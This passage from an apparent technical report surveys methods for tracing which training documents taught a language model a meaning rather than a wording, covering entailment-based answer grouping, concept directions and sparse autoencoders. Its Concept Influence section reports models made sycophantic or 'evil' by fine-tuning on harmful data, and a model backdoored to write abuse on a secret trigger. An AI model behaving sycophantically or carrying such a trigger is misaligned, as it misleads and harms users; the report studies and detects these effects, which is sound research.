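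The estimate is more precise when K is larger. In the Harrow example, the standard deviation of influence across wordings is 0.25 for B but only 0.03 for A. With K = 50, the score is 0 ± 0.035 for B and 0.12 ± 0.004 for A, which is enough to separate them. With K = 5, there is an 8% chance that all five samples are the original wording, in which case B ranks first, as it does on the string measurement. A real corpus contains millions of documents, so some documents like B will score high by chance unless K is large.

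Subtracting a baseline can reduce this noise. The gradient's average over all N samples has an expected value of zero, so subtracting it from the average over the K samples in C removes variation that both averages share. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does this when training models. The paper offers no guarantee that the variance will fall, but it generally did in the paper's tests, especially with few samples. The idea comes from an older family of training methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these methods subtract a baseline from each completion's reward, then multiply the result by that completion's gradient.

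For attribution, the difference between the two averages equals (1 − K/N) times the difference between the average inside C and the average outside it. If a document's influence varies about as much outside C as inside, the baseline multiplies the variance by roughly 1 − P(C). It therefore halves the variance in the Harrow example and removes nearly all of it when P(C) is 0.99, where the gradient is smallest and the noise matters most. It hardly helps when the meaning is rare. If all N samples fall in C, the estimate is zero, so the method needs at least one sample outside C.

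Rare meanings have the opposite problem. With P(C) = 0.01 and N = 100, there is a 37% chance that no sample falls in C. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same average in training, treats the estimate as zero in that case. This multiplies its expected value by 1 − (1 − P(C))^N, although the estimate is unbiased whenever at least one sample falls in C. In attribution, the output someone wants to explain is already a member of C, so they could add it to the sample. But if it is the only member of C in the sample, the estimate is the same as the string measurement.

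The samples also have to come from the distribution whose gradient is being computed. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens during generation, which changes the probabilities, so the zero-average result no longer holds. Averaging the log-probability over tokens causes a similar problem, because the adjusted values are no longer probabilities and can add up to more than 1. Research on uncertainty often uses both adjustments, so its code needs changes before use in attribution.

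### A derivation that nobody has tested on text

No published study appears to have run training-data attribution on meaning classes of text, and the construction here is derived from known parts. *Concept Influence* allows any differentiable measurement function, although the example it gives is the summed loss on a fixed set of test texts. P(C) is differentiable as long as something other than the model under study determines which answers belong to C. If the model itself determined membership, membership could change abruptly as the model's parameters changed.

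The closest precedent, from robotics, is *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much each human demonstration influences the success of a robot that learns by imitation. The trained robot's own attempts at a task are recorded, and each success is scored 1 and each failure −1. The expected score is then 2P(C) − 1, where C is the set of successful attempts. The method averages a demonstration's influence on the actions in each attempt, weighted by the attempt's score. Apart from constant factors, this average is the demonstration's influence on P(C). Training on demonstrations chosen this way matched the best published results on a simulated benchmark with less than 33% of the data.

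This is encouraging because the method worked with a class whose members nobody could list. But it is much easier to define a robot's success than to define whether two texts mean the same thing, and the goal was to improve the robot, not to find where a particular behaviour came from.

Two methods come closer to text. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of training samples on an approximation of the reward a model earns on its own outputs. One of its tests involves reducing toxicity, but toxic texts can have nothing else in common, so this is not a test of meaning. The Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues weights sampled completions by another model's grades. If the grade were 1 for completions that mean the same as the original output and 0 for the rest, the gradient would point in the direction of ∇P(C). The software for a first experiment may therefore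 already exist.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by two-way entailment, which counts two answers as having the same meaning if each follows from the other, given the question. The question is needed because an answer such as "Paris" makes no claim on its own. To check entailment, they used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Each new answer joins a group if it and one member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. On 300 generated answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the classifier's accuracy was 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

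*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. The spread of probability across meanings separated right from wrong answers better than the spread across strings, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning captures information that string probabilities miss. But attribution requires one particular group to contain the answers that belong in it, whereas detecting errors only requires knowing roughly how many different things the model says.

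Attribution is easier in another respect, because it only requires deciding whether each sample belongs to C. A judge can compare each sample with the original output and ignore how the samples relate to one another. For 100 samples, this takes 200 entailment checks.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared automatic groups with those of a human annotator. They used 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, with 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often the two groupings agreed on whether a pair of answers belonged together:

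| Method | Questions where the annotator found several meanings | Questions where the annotator found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 84% | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, small classifier | 85% | 89% |
| Similarity of embeddings (five versions) | 66–82% | 60–80% |

In the last column, every disagreement is a pair of answers that the annotator thought meant the same but the method separated. The two entailment methods separated 20% and 11% of the pairs that the annotator considered equivalent. There was only one annotator, and nobody knows how often a second would have agreed, so some of the disagreement may come from borderline cases.

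McCabe and colleagues also found that ten samples, a typical number in this research, are too few to reveal all the meanings a model might express. Under a simple assumption about how common each meaning is, ten samples will probably miss at least one if there are more than four meanings. This matters less for attribution than for measuring uncertainty, because the missing meanings all lie outside C.

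Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, investigated the causes of the errors, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each test. Entailment models often separated two correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as a three-word reply and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Such pairs had an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. General-purpose embeddings instead rated contradictory answers as too similar, with an average of 0.91 when only the key fact differed. The internal states of language models were not much better, at 0.87 for contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital."

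These two kinds of error affect attribution differently. If the judge wrongly leaves the third Harrow wording out of C, B gains 0.02 and A gains 0.05, so A still ranks first. If it also leaves out the second wording, only the original string remains, and B ranks first.

Grouping contradictory answers can do more damage. Suppose "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1934." has a probability of 0.10 and the judge puts it in C. Training on A makes the model more certain of 1932, so the probability of this wrong answer falls to 0.05. Training on B favours its phrasing and raises it to 0.12. The total probability of C then rises by only 0.01 from A, but by 0.02 from B. Including this one wrong answer again ranks B, the document with the shared wording, above A, the true source, partly because A loses credit for making the wrong answer less likely. For attribution, a judge that is too strict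 is therefore usually safer than one that is too lenient, and embedding similarity is a poor choice.

Hoche and colleagues address this by training an encoder specifically to compare answers to the same question. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model mark them right or wrong. They then trained the encoder to place two correct answers close together and a correct and an incorrect answer far apart. Because right and wrong answers to the same question use similar words, the encoder has to tell them apart by the fact they state. Existing methods detected wrong answers better with this encoder in 120 of 126 comparisons. It also cut the time for comparing 20 answers from over a second to about 0.03 seconds.

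The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which fails for questions like the one about Beethoven. The training pairs also never include two wrong answers with the same meaning, although the encoder did match one such pair in a demonstration. The main experiments measured how well each method detects wrong answers, so they don't establish how closely the new groups match human ones. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, still uses the original kind of classifier. A current large model would probably be a better judge than GPT-3.5 or a small classifier, but it would be slower.

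### How fine the classes should be

Even with perfect entailment judgments, the method can separate answers whose differences don't matter. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB launched its digital television service. Some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly classified the model as uncertain.

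Attribution can avoid this problem by defining C as the set of all answers that entail the claim of interest. The gradient formula holds for any set of completions, so the answers in C don't need to have identical meanings. "It opened on 3 May 1932" then counts as stating that the bridge opened in 1932, and so does a longer answer that adds the name of the engineer. A document that only makes the model mention the engineer more often moves probability from some members of C to others, so its effect cancels in the same way as a change of phrasing.

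Someone can also measure coarse and fine classes together. Because every answer that gives 1932 also places the opening in the 1930s:

**log P(1932) = log P(1930s) + log P(1932, given the 1930s)**

In the earlier example with ten equally likely years, the document about a bridge-building programme raised the probability of 1932 from 0.08 to 0.09, and Document A raised it from 0.08 to 0.40. For the programme document, the whole increase is in the first term, because 1932 remains one of ten equally likely years. For Document A, the first term rises by 0.06 and the second by 1.55. The two terms therefore distinguish a document that helped the model guess the decade from one that taught it the year. The same samples can provide influence scores for both terms.

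Near-equivalence causes another difficulty because, unlike strict entailment, it isn't transitive. A lenient judge might accept "opened around 1932" as equivalent to both "opened in 1932" and "opened in the early 1930s", but reject those two as equivalent to each other. Kuhn and colleagues' procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each group, so the groups would then depend on the order of the samples. All three answers end up together if "around 1932" comes first, but "in the early 1930s" ends up in a separate group if "in 1932" comes first.

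Comparing every sample with the original output, or with a written statement of the claim, makes the order irrelevant. A grade between 0 and 1 can also replace the yes-or-no decision. The measurement function is then the logarithm of the sum, over all completions, of probability times grade, and its gradient is again a weighted average over samples. This avoids a sharp boundary, but someone still has to decide what grade "around 1932" should get.

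### Outputs longer than a sentence

A model almost never repeats the whole meaning of a long output. Suppose a paragraph makes ten independent claims and each has a 50% chance of appearing in a new sample. All ten will appear together in about one sample in a thousand, and twenty such claims in about one in a million. In practice, C would then contain only the original output, and the estimate would be the same as the string measurement.

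Farquhar and colleagues faced the same problem with biographies and solved it by splitting them into single claims. They extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Regenerating each sentence in its place didn't work, since the new sentence often covered a different subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession. For each claim, they had a language model write questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They could then group the answers to each question by meaning in the usual way.

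This adds computation, because a seven-claim biography requires at least seven query gradients and seven searches of the training data, and each gradient requires many more than three samples. Producing a single ranking for the whole biography also requires deciding how to combine the claims. Summing the influences on log P(C) gives more weight to claims that the model rarely makes, because the gradient of log P(C) is the gradient of P(C) divided by P(C). *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in training, where inputs with rare successes get more weight. Summing the influences on P(C) itself avoids this extra weighting.

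The questions also change what f measures. "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" tests whether the model can give the date, but not why it mentioned the bridge. Someone could instead keep the original prompt, sample complete biographies, and check which ones entail each claim. The same samples would then serve for every claim, but this method works only for claims the model makes fairly often.

The direction of the question also matters. "Which bridge opened in 1932?" tests the same fact as "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" but asks for the name instead of the year. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sentence had much less influence when it gave the information in the opposite order from the query. A document could therefore rank highly for one question and not for the other. Using several questions per claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do, reduces this dependence but requires even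 more computation.

Splitting a text into claims also discards any meaning that comes from their combination. A paragraph can mislead through its selection of statements even if each one is true and familiar. The search would then return sources for each statement but none for the false impression. It would likewise miss the sources of a plot or an argument, unless someone writes down the plot or the conclusion as a separate claim and finds a judge able to recognise it in new samples.

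### Randomness between training runs

For a given model and prompt, P(C) is a fixed number. It has to be estimated from samples because nobody can sum the probabilities of every text in the class, and the estimate improves with more samples. Retraining adds another source of randomness, since two runs on identical data can produce different models. P(C) might be 0.4 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and drawing more samples from either doesn't reduce that difference.

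Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, include this second kind of randomness in what they attribute. They treat a trained model as one draw from all the models the same data could have produced, and ask how removing a training example would change the distribution of some measurement across training runs. The change could be in the mean, the variance, or the distribution as a whole.

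The training examples that most affect a model's average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much its predictions vary between training runs. In a small regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, some training images affected the variance but had little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed these predicted effects. Both experiments used small models, not language models.

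The measurement in this framework could be P(C), the probability that a sample from the model expresses the meaning C. A document might leave the average P(C) across runs at 0.5 but move the individual values from all being close to 0.5 to half being near 0.1 and half near 0.9. An attribution method that predicts only the mean of P(C) would give that document a score of about zero, even though it changes P(C) in nearly every run.

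Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a better justification for influence functions, whose usual derivation fits neural networks poorly. They show that, under different assumptions, the same formula approximates the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has many minima.

Variation between runs also determines how much retraining is needed to test P(C) directly. Suppose P(C) has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs and Document A raises its average by 0.06. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.02 would require training about 50 models with the document and 50 without it, however many completions each model generates.

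## Measuring an internal representation of the concept

Paraphrases and meaning classes both describe content through the sentences that express it. A researcher can also measure content inside the model, where some patterns of activity correspond to recognisable concepts. If a pattern represents "bridge" or "evil", its strength can serve as the measurement function, and the influence score then estimates which training documents made it stronger.

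### Finding a concept direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token an activation, a list of usually several thousand numbers. Write a(x) for the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads the text x, either at one token or averaged over all of them. A concept direction v is another list of the same length, and the measurement is their dot product:

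**f = v · a(x)**

One way to find v is to train a probe, a simple classifier that separates activations on texts that express the concept from activations on texts that don't. The classifier's weights then serve as v. A simpler method, which *SLAM* (2026) uses to build its directions, is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) on harmful answers and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then v is (3, 0), and the second number has no effect on f. However, v will reflect every difference between the two sets, so if the harmful answers are also longer, v will partly measure length.

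A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. It turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

**z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec**

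Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry of z is called a feature, and its column in W_dec is a direction v. To learn what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

The list has to be long because models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) warns that this overlap makes the assumption of one direction per concept weaker as models grow.

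### From an influence score to a dot product

*Concept Influence* puts this f into the usual influence formula. Let J_x be the table of slopes that records how each number in a(x) changes with each of the model's parameters. The gradient of f is then J_xᵀv, and the score becomes:

**influence of z on f = −(J_xᵀv) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)**

(The paper omits the minus sign, which only reverses the ranking.) ∇f no longer contains the probabilities of the output's tokens, so it also lacks the factor 1 − p that gives phrasing more weight than well-learned facts. But the document's gradient, ∇L(z), still contains that factor, and x is still a particular text, so its wording can affect the score through J_x.

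The paper then simplifies the formula in four steps:

1. Ignore H. By the chain rule, ∇L(z) equals J_zᵀg, where g is the slope of the document's loss with respect to its activation. The score is now −v · (J_x J_zᵀ) · g.
2. Ignore J_x J_zᵀ as well, which leaves −v · g.
3. Approximate −g by the difference between two activations, one on the training answer and one on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This gives the *projection difference*, v · [a(training answer) − a(model's answer)].
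4. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v · a(training answer). The paper calls this the *vector filter*.

The second step discards the most because it removes J_x J_zᵀ, which describes how a training step on the document would change the activation on x. Without this term, the formula no longer depends on x, so every query about the same concept gets the same ranking. After the fourth step, the formula measures only how strongly the document itself activates the concept. This measures resemblance using the model's own representation instead of shared words.

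The third and fourth scores can rank training answers differently. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 5 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer has 4.8. Another training answer has a projection of 3, and the model's own answer has 0. The vector filter ranks the first higher, by 5 to 3, while the projection difference ranks the second higher, by 3 to 0.2. The model has more to learn from the second answer, much as it learned more from the early local history of Harrow than from the later guidebook.

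The simplifications save a lot of time. These are the paper's timings for 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function with a string measurement | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures exclude the time to compute the inverse Hessian. At these speeds on the same hardware, scoring the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take more than 13 years with Concept Influence and about eight months with the vector filter.

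### Filtering out harmful training data

In its main experiments, *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. Such data can cause emergent misalignment. The study ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" or a "sycophancy" direction, removed those at one end of the ranking, and retrained the model. A language model then rated the retrained model's answers for the trait.

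Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially. Training only on the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected part. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data were similar to the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't activate an "evil" direction much, even if training on it has bad effects.

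No method was best in every case. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of real conversations between people and assistants. Training on all the English data raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest, the model still scored 67, and its evil score was only 0.8. The vector filter needed the least compute of the methods and gave the best result on real data. Part of the reduction in evil score may come from training on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of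 data.

In an example that bears more directly on wording, a fine-tuned model was asked about revenge and recommended a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to group the influential training examples by subject. The top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food with the string measurement, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime with the "evil" direction. The paper also reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with the direction, but that ratio means little because the two scores have different units. The difference in subject matter is more informative, although it comes from a single query.

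These results concern traits, and finding the source of a fact is harder. Half of each dataset was harmful by design, so a method could succeed by sorting the data into two large groups, whereas a fact may have one source among millions of documents. The right choice of v is also unclear. The Harrow fact links a bridge to a year, but a direction for Harrow or for 1932 would favour any page on that subject.

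The choice of x can supply the link. Let x be "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in", and let v be the direction that the model's output step uses for the token "1932". At the last layer, f is the raw score for "1932", which is one of the three functions that Chang and colleagues compared. For a one-token answer, measuring a direction at the last layer is therefore almost the same as the string measurement. An earlier layer might represent the year in a way that depends less on the token, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether that helps to find the source. The vector filter can't be used here because it ignores x.

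### Separating the concepts in one image

Images show more clearly why someone might want to attribute one concept at a time. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pencil drawing of Pikachu. The character's owner would want to find training images of Pikachu, but methods that attribute the whole picture tend to return other pencil drawings.

Their method works on diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model predicts the noise once for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and once for "pencil drawing". Subtracting the second prediction from the first removes most of what the prompts share and leaves a vector that represents Pikachu. The measurement function is a loss whose gradient moves the model's predictions further along this vector. Unlike v in Concept Influence, the vector is a difference between the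 model's outputs, so nobody has to choose a layer or train a probe.

Park and colleagues distinguish *global* from *local* attribution. Global attribution averages over many images that the model might generate, to find which training images shaped its general concept of a dog. Local attribution uses the noise that produced one particular image, to find which training images shaped the dog in that picture. For a generated dog that looked like a bulldog, local attribution retrieved images of bulldogs. Similarly, averaging f over many different texts measures a concept in general, while using only the model's own output as x measures how the concept appears in that output.

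In one test, they trained a model on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then had it generate red triangles, which it had never seen. They counted how many of the top ten training images had the right shape or the right colour:

| Method | Right shape | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DAS and D-TRAK (whole image) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK (whole image) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

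DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles. However, the comparison favored Concept-TRAK because it produced a separate ranking for each concept, while the other methods produced one ranking for both. No training image was both red and triangular, so a single ranking could not average more than 0.50, and two of the three methods reached that limit. A second test used photographs of faces and excluded smiling men with glasses from training. A single ranking could then average at most 0.67. DAS reached that limit, while Concept-TRAK scored 0.97. These tests show the benefit of ranking images for each concept separately, but provide little evidence about which method estimates influence better.

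A third test measured how well each method could find the few example images that had taught a model a new concept, mixed in with 100,000 others. On 48 test images, TRAK found 4% of the examples in its top ten. Measuring the concept instead of the whole image raised this to 26%, and a new loss for the training images raised it to 34%. Removing random noise from the calculation raised it to 56%, and scaling the gradients from each step to the same length raised it to 96%. Most of the gain came from these last two changes, which made the estimate more stable. The same could be true of text, where a better measurement function might show little benefit until the estimator also improves.

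### Tracing one component of a model

Retraining provides stronger evidence that influence on a model's internals can be real. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the loss on a test example with a score for how well one component performs its function, and restricts the gradients and the Hessian to that component's parameters. Its main example is the induction head, a component that helps a model copy patterns. If "Harrow Bridge" appeared earlier in a text and "Harrow" appears again, an induction head makes "Bridge" more likely.

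The experiments repeated part of the original training of four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the same random seeds and data order. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the appearance of induction heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the influential examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did.

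The influential texts were repetitive XML, LaTeX and computer code, and even strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". None of them describes copying, but like the JavaScript function for finding slopes, they provide practice at a method without containing any particular answer. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in these texts and write programs to generate more of them. Adding this artificial data raised the induction score by 10–16% in all four models.

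This is good evidence that the influence formula can work with an internal measurement, but an induction head is a mechanism, not an idea. The paper's tests on sparse autoencoder features, which are closer to ideas, were preliminary and produced examples rather than retraining results.

### Searching the corpus with an internal state

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gave up estimating influence because the inverse Hessian is too expensive at their scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, has built-in concept directions, with names for more than 33,000 of them. To find training text related to an output, they proceed as follows:

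1. Split the output into chunks and average the model's internal states over each chunk.
2. Use a small network to convert this average into the format of a different model's text embeddings.
3. Compare the result with stored embeddings of about 11 billion chunks of training text, and return the closest ones.

The stored index is 808 gigabytes, about a hundredth the size of TrackStar's, even though TrackStar's covered far fewer passages. Madsen and colleagues describe the method as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". In this report's terms, it finds resemblance. DataDignity, covered in the next section, also uses activations to retrieve sources.

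They report that the index has a recall@10 of 96.8%, measured by searching for the embeddings of 1,000 chunks already in the index and checking whether each search returned the matching chunk. This shows that compressing the index did little harm, but not how often the search finds the source of something the model wrote, since those queries must also pass through the conversion in the second step. The final comparison also depends on the other model's embeddings, which can affect the results if they favor shared wording.

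### Whether activations ignore wording

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this weakness with sets of three texts much like the Harrow sentence and its two documents:

- Original: "Justin Fleming was originally from"
- Paraphrase: "Justin Fleming was native to"
- Distractor: "Andrew Durante is originally from"

A layer passes if its activations on the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time. The researchers ran 125,000 of these comparisons on facts about people and places and another 4,752 on image captions, using versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two embedding models.

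Shared wording caused errors at every layer of the ordinary language models, though later layers did better. The activations often got worse at separating meanings around 40–60% of the way through the model, even though a simple classifier also had the most trouble recovering the exact tokens there. A layer could therefore lose information about the exact words without representing the meaning well.

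The embedding models were almost perfect on the facts, where a different name makes the distractor easy to identify. They did much worse on captions such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", where the distractor changes "inside" to "outside". A good embedding model should therefore easily identify the Selwick Bridge document as a distractor, but a document that gave the wrong year for the Harrow Bridge might be hard to identify.

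The dip in the middle seems to conflict with Grosse and colleagues' finding that the middle third of the layers gave the most abstract matches. But they compared the gradients of those layers' parameters, while Rizwan and colleagues compared activations, and the two may behave differently. The choice of layer could matter for Concept Influence, which took its directions from layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 16 of 32 in Llama. If those models follow the same pattern, layer 20 comes after the dip and layer 16 is in the middle of it.

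However, the test compares whole activations, so a layer can fail it even if one direction in that layer represents content regardless of wording. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing content and the second representing wording. The original is (1, 2), the paraphrase is (1, −2) and the distractor is (−1, 2). The layer fails because the original is closer to the distractor, at a distance of 2, than to the paraphrase, at a distance of 4. But projecting onto the direction (1, 0) gives 1 for both the original and the paraphrase, and −1 for the distractor.

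Do the directions that researchers actually find behave like this? Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of each feature's favourite words into text without any reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45–90% of the features to some degree. (The range includes small effects.)

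Another language model tried to build counterexamples for 248 of the features that passed. It wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased real reasoning, keeping the meaning, until the feature barely activated. All 248 features failed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". A document would then score highly on a "reasoning" direction because it contained the right phrase, which is the same bias as before but harder to notice.

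Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose reasoning activates one direction for the word "wait" with strength 1, and 100 other directions with strength 0.1 each, because people can reason in many different ways. Together, the 100 directions have the same total length as the one for "wait". But a typical penalty for keeping features sparse shrinks every strength by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero, which leaves "wait" at 0.8 and removes the other 100 directions.

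Their evidence about single features of this kind is strong but limited. The counterexamples show that wording can make a feature respond incorrectly, but not how often this happens in ordinary text. Reasoning may also be unusually hard to capture in one direction, and the researchers leave open the possibility that it is spread over many features. A fact about one bridge could be easier to capture this way. The tests on "evil" directions didn't include paraphrases or distractors, so it is unclear how much those directions depend on particular words.

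Even with a perfect v, attribution could still depend on the wording of x, because a document must still change the activation on x to receive credit. Rizwan and colleagues studied model editing, which changes a model's parameters to replace one fact. After an edit, the model's most likely answer changed for 56.6% of unrelated questions with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. Parameter updates therefore affect similarly worded questions somewhat more often. Averaging f over several paraphrases of x could reduce this effect, and would combine this approach with the earlier one.

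### Whether the concept affects the output

A concept can be active in a model without affecting what the model writes. A model that reads about the Harrow Bridge may represent bridges, rivers and the 1930s, but use only some of them in its answer. Madsen and colleagues make the same objection to probes, which show that a classifier can recover information from a model but not that the model uses it.

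Researchers usually respond by adding v to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the output changes. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites several studies in which features from sparse autoencoders controlled outputs in this way. But such a test can show that v affects the output without showing what v represents. For example, adding a direction for the word "wait" will make a model write "wait" more often, and this may look like more reasoning. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three supposed reasoning features, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

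Steerling avoids part of the problem because it computes the score of each output token as a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The contribution of "bridge" to the word "crossing" is therefore an exact number, which could be used as the measurement function. A document would then get credit for strengthening a concept only to the extent that the concept made the output more likely. In an ordinary model, multiplying the activation along v by its estimated effect on the output's probability would give a rough equivalent.

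### Choosing a direction that others would also find

Someone has to choose v, just as they would have to decide which paraphrases or answers count as the same idea. The choice of v is harder to check, because v is a list of several thousand numbers and people can't tell what it means by reading it.

*Concept Influence* includes a small experiment that relies less on the researcher's judgment. A 33-million-parameter model learned to write abuse whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. Comparing sparse features from before and after this training identified new features without any knowledge of the trigger. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features found the responsible ones with a recall@10 of up to 0.963. But every responsible example contained the same trigger and similar abuse, so the experiment doesn't separate content from wording. The method also works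 only for something a model learned between two known points in training.

Sparse autoencoders also don't reliably find the same features twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of them on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders shared 30% of their features, and in the much smaller Pythia-160M they shared 42%. Many features that appeared in only one autoencoder were still interpretable, so a plausible label doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature.

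Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The stable features accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. The unstable features responded more often to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Using only stable features should therefore reduce the dependence on wording as well as on chance.

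Both studies define stability loosely, though, counting two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7. Since the influence score is linear in v, a direction at that limit gives each document 0.7 times its score for the original direction plus 0.71 times its score for an orthogonal one. If the two parts vary equally and independently, the new scores have a correlation of only 0.7 with the originals, so the top ten documents for two features that count as the same could be quite different.

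Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space in every run. This suggests measuring how much of an activation lies in the whole region instead of along one direction. The result would be easier to reproduce, but a region may contain several concepts, so the measurement would be less informative about any one of them.

### The same direction in a retrained model

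An influence score is meant to predict what would happen if training had left a document out. The probability of a string or a meaning is well defined in any retrained model, because both models write in the same language. But a direction found in the original model may not represent the same concept in the retrained one. For example, a retrained model could swap the first and second numbers in every activation and adjust its later layers to match. Its outputs would be identical, but f would change because v = (3, 0) would now measure the wrong number.

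For fine-tuning, this is a modest worry. Both the original and retrained models start from the same parameters and usually stay close to them, so v probably keeps its meaning. Grosse and colleagues' more cautious reading of influence functions, as the effect of nudging the finished model, avoids the problem for the same reason. *Concept Influence* also tested its rankings by judging what the retrained models wrote, which doesn't require v to mean anything in those models. This test supports the rankings as predictions of behaviour, but it doesn't check the quantity the formula describes.

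Retraining from scratch is more difficult. If the random seed and the order of the data also change, there is no reason to expect v to still represent the concept. A researcher could instead recompute v for each new model, for instance as the difference between the model's average activations on the same two sets of texts. Then v depends on the parameters, so the gradient of f needs a second term for the change in v. The published formula treats v as fixed and omits that term. Including it would be possible for a difference of averages, which has a simple derivative, but much harder for a sparse autoencoder, where a small change in training can replace one feature with another.

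## Testing content attribution with facts planted in training data

Researchers who ask where a model learned the opening date of a real bridge can't be sure they have found every page that gives the date. They can avoid this problem by inventing a fact, because the model can only have learned it from documents they wrote.

An experiment with planted facts has five steps:

1. Invent some facts that the model can't already know.
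2. Write several documents that state each fact in different words.
3. Train the model on these documents, mixed with others.
4. Ask about each fact in wording that none of its documents uses, and check that the model answers correctly.
5. Rank all the training documents with an attribution method, and count how many of the fact's own documents come out on top.

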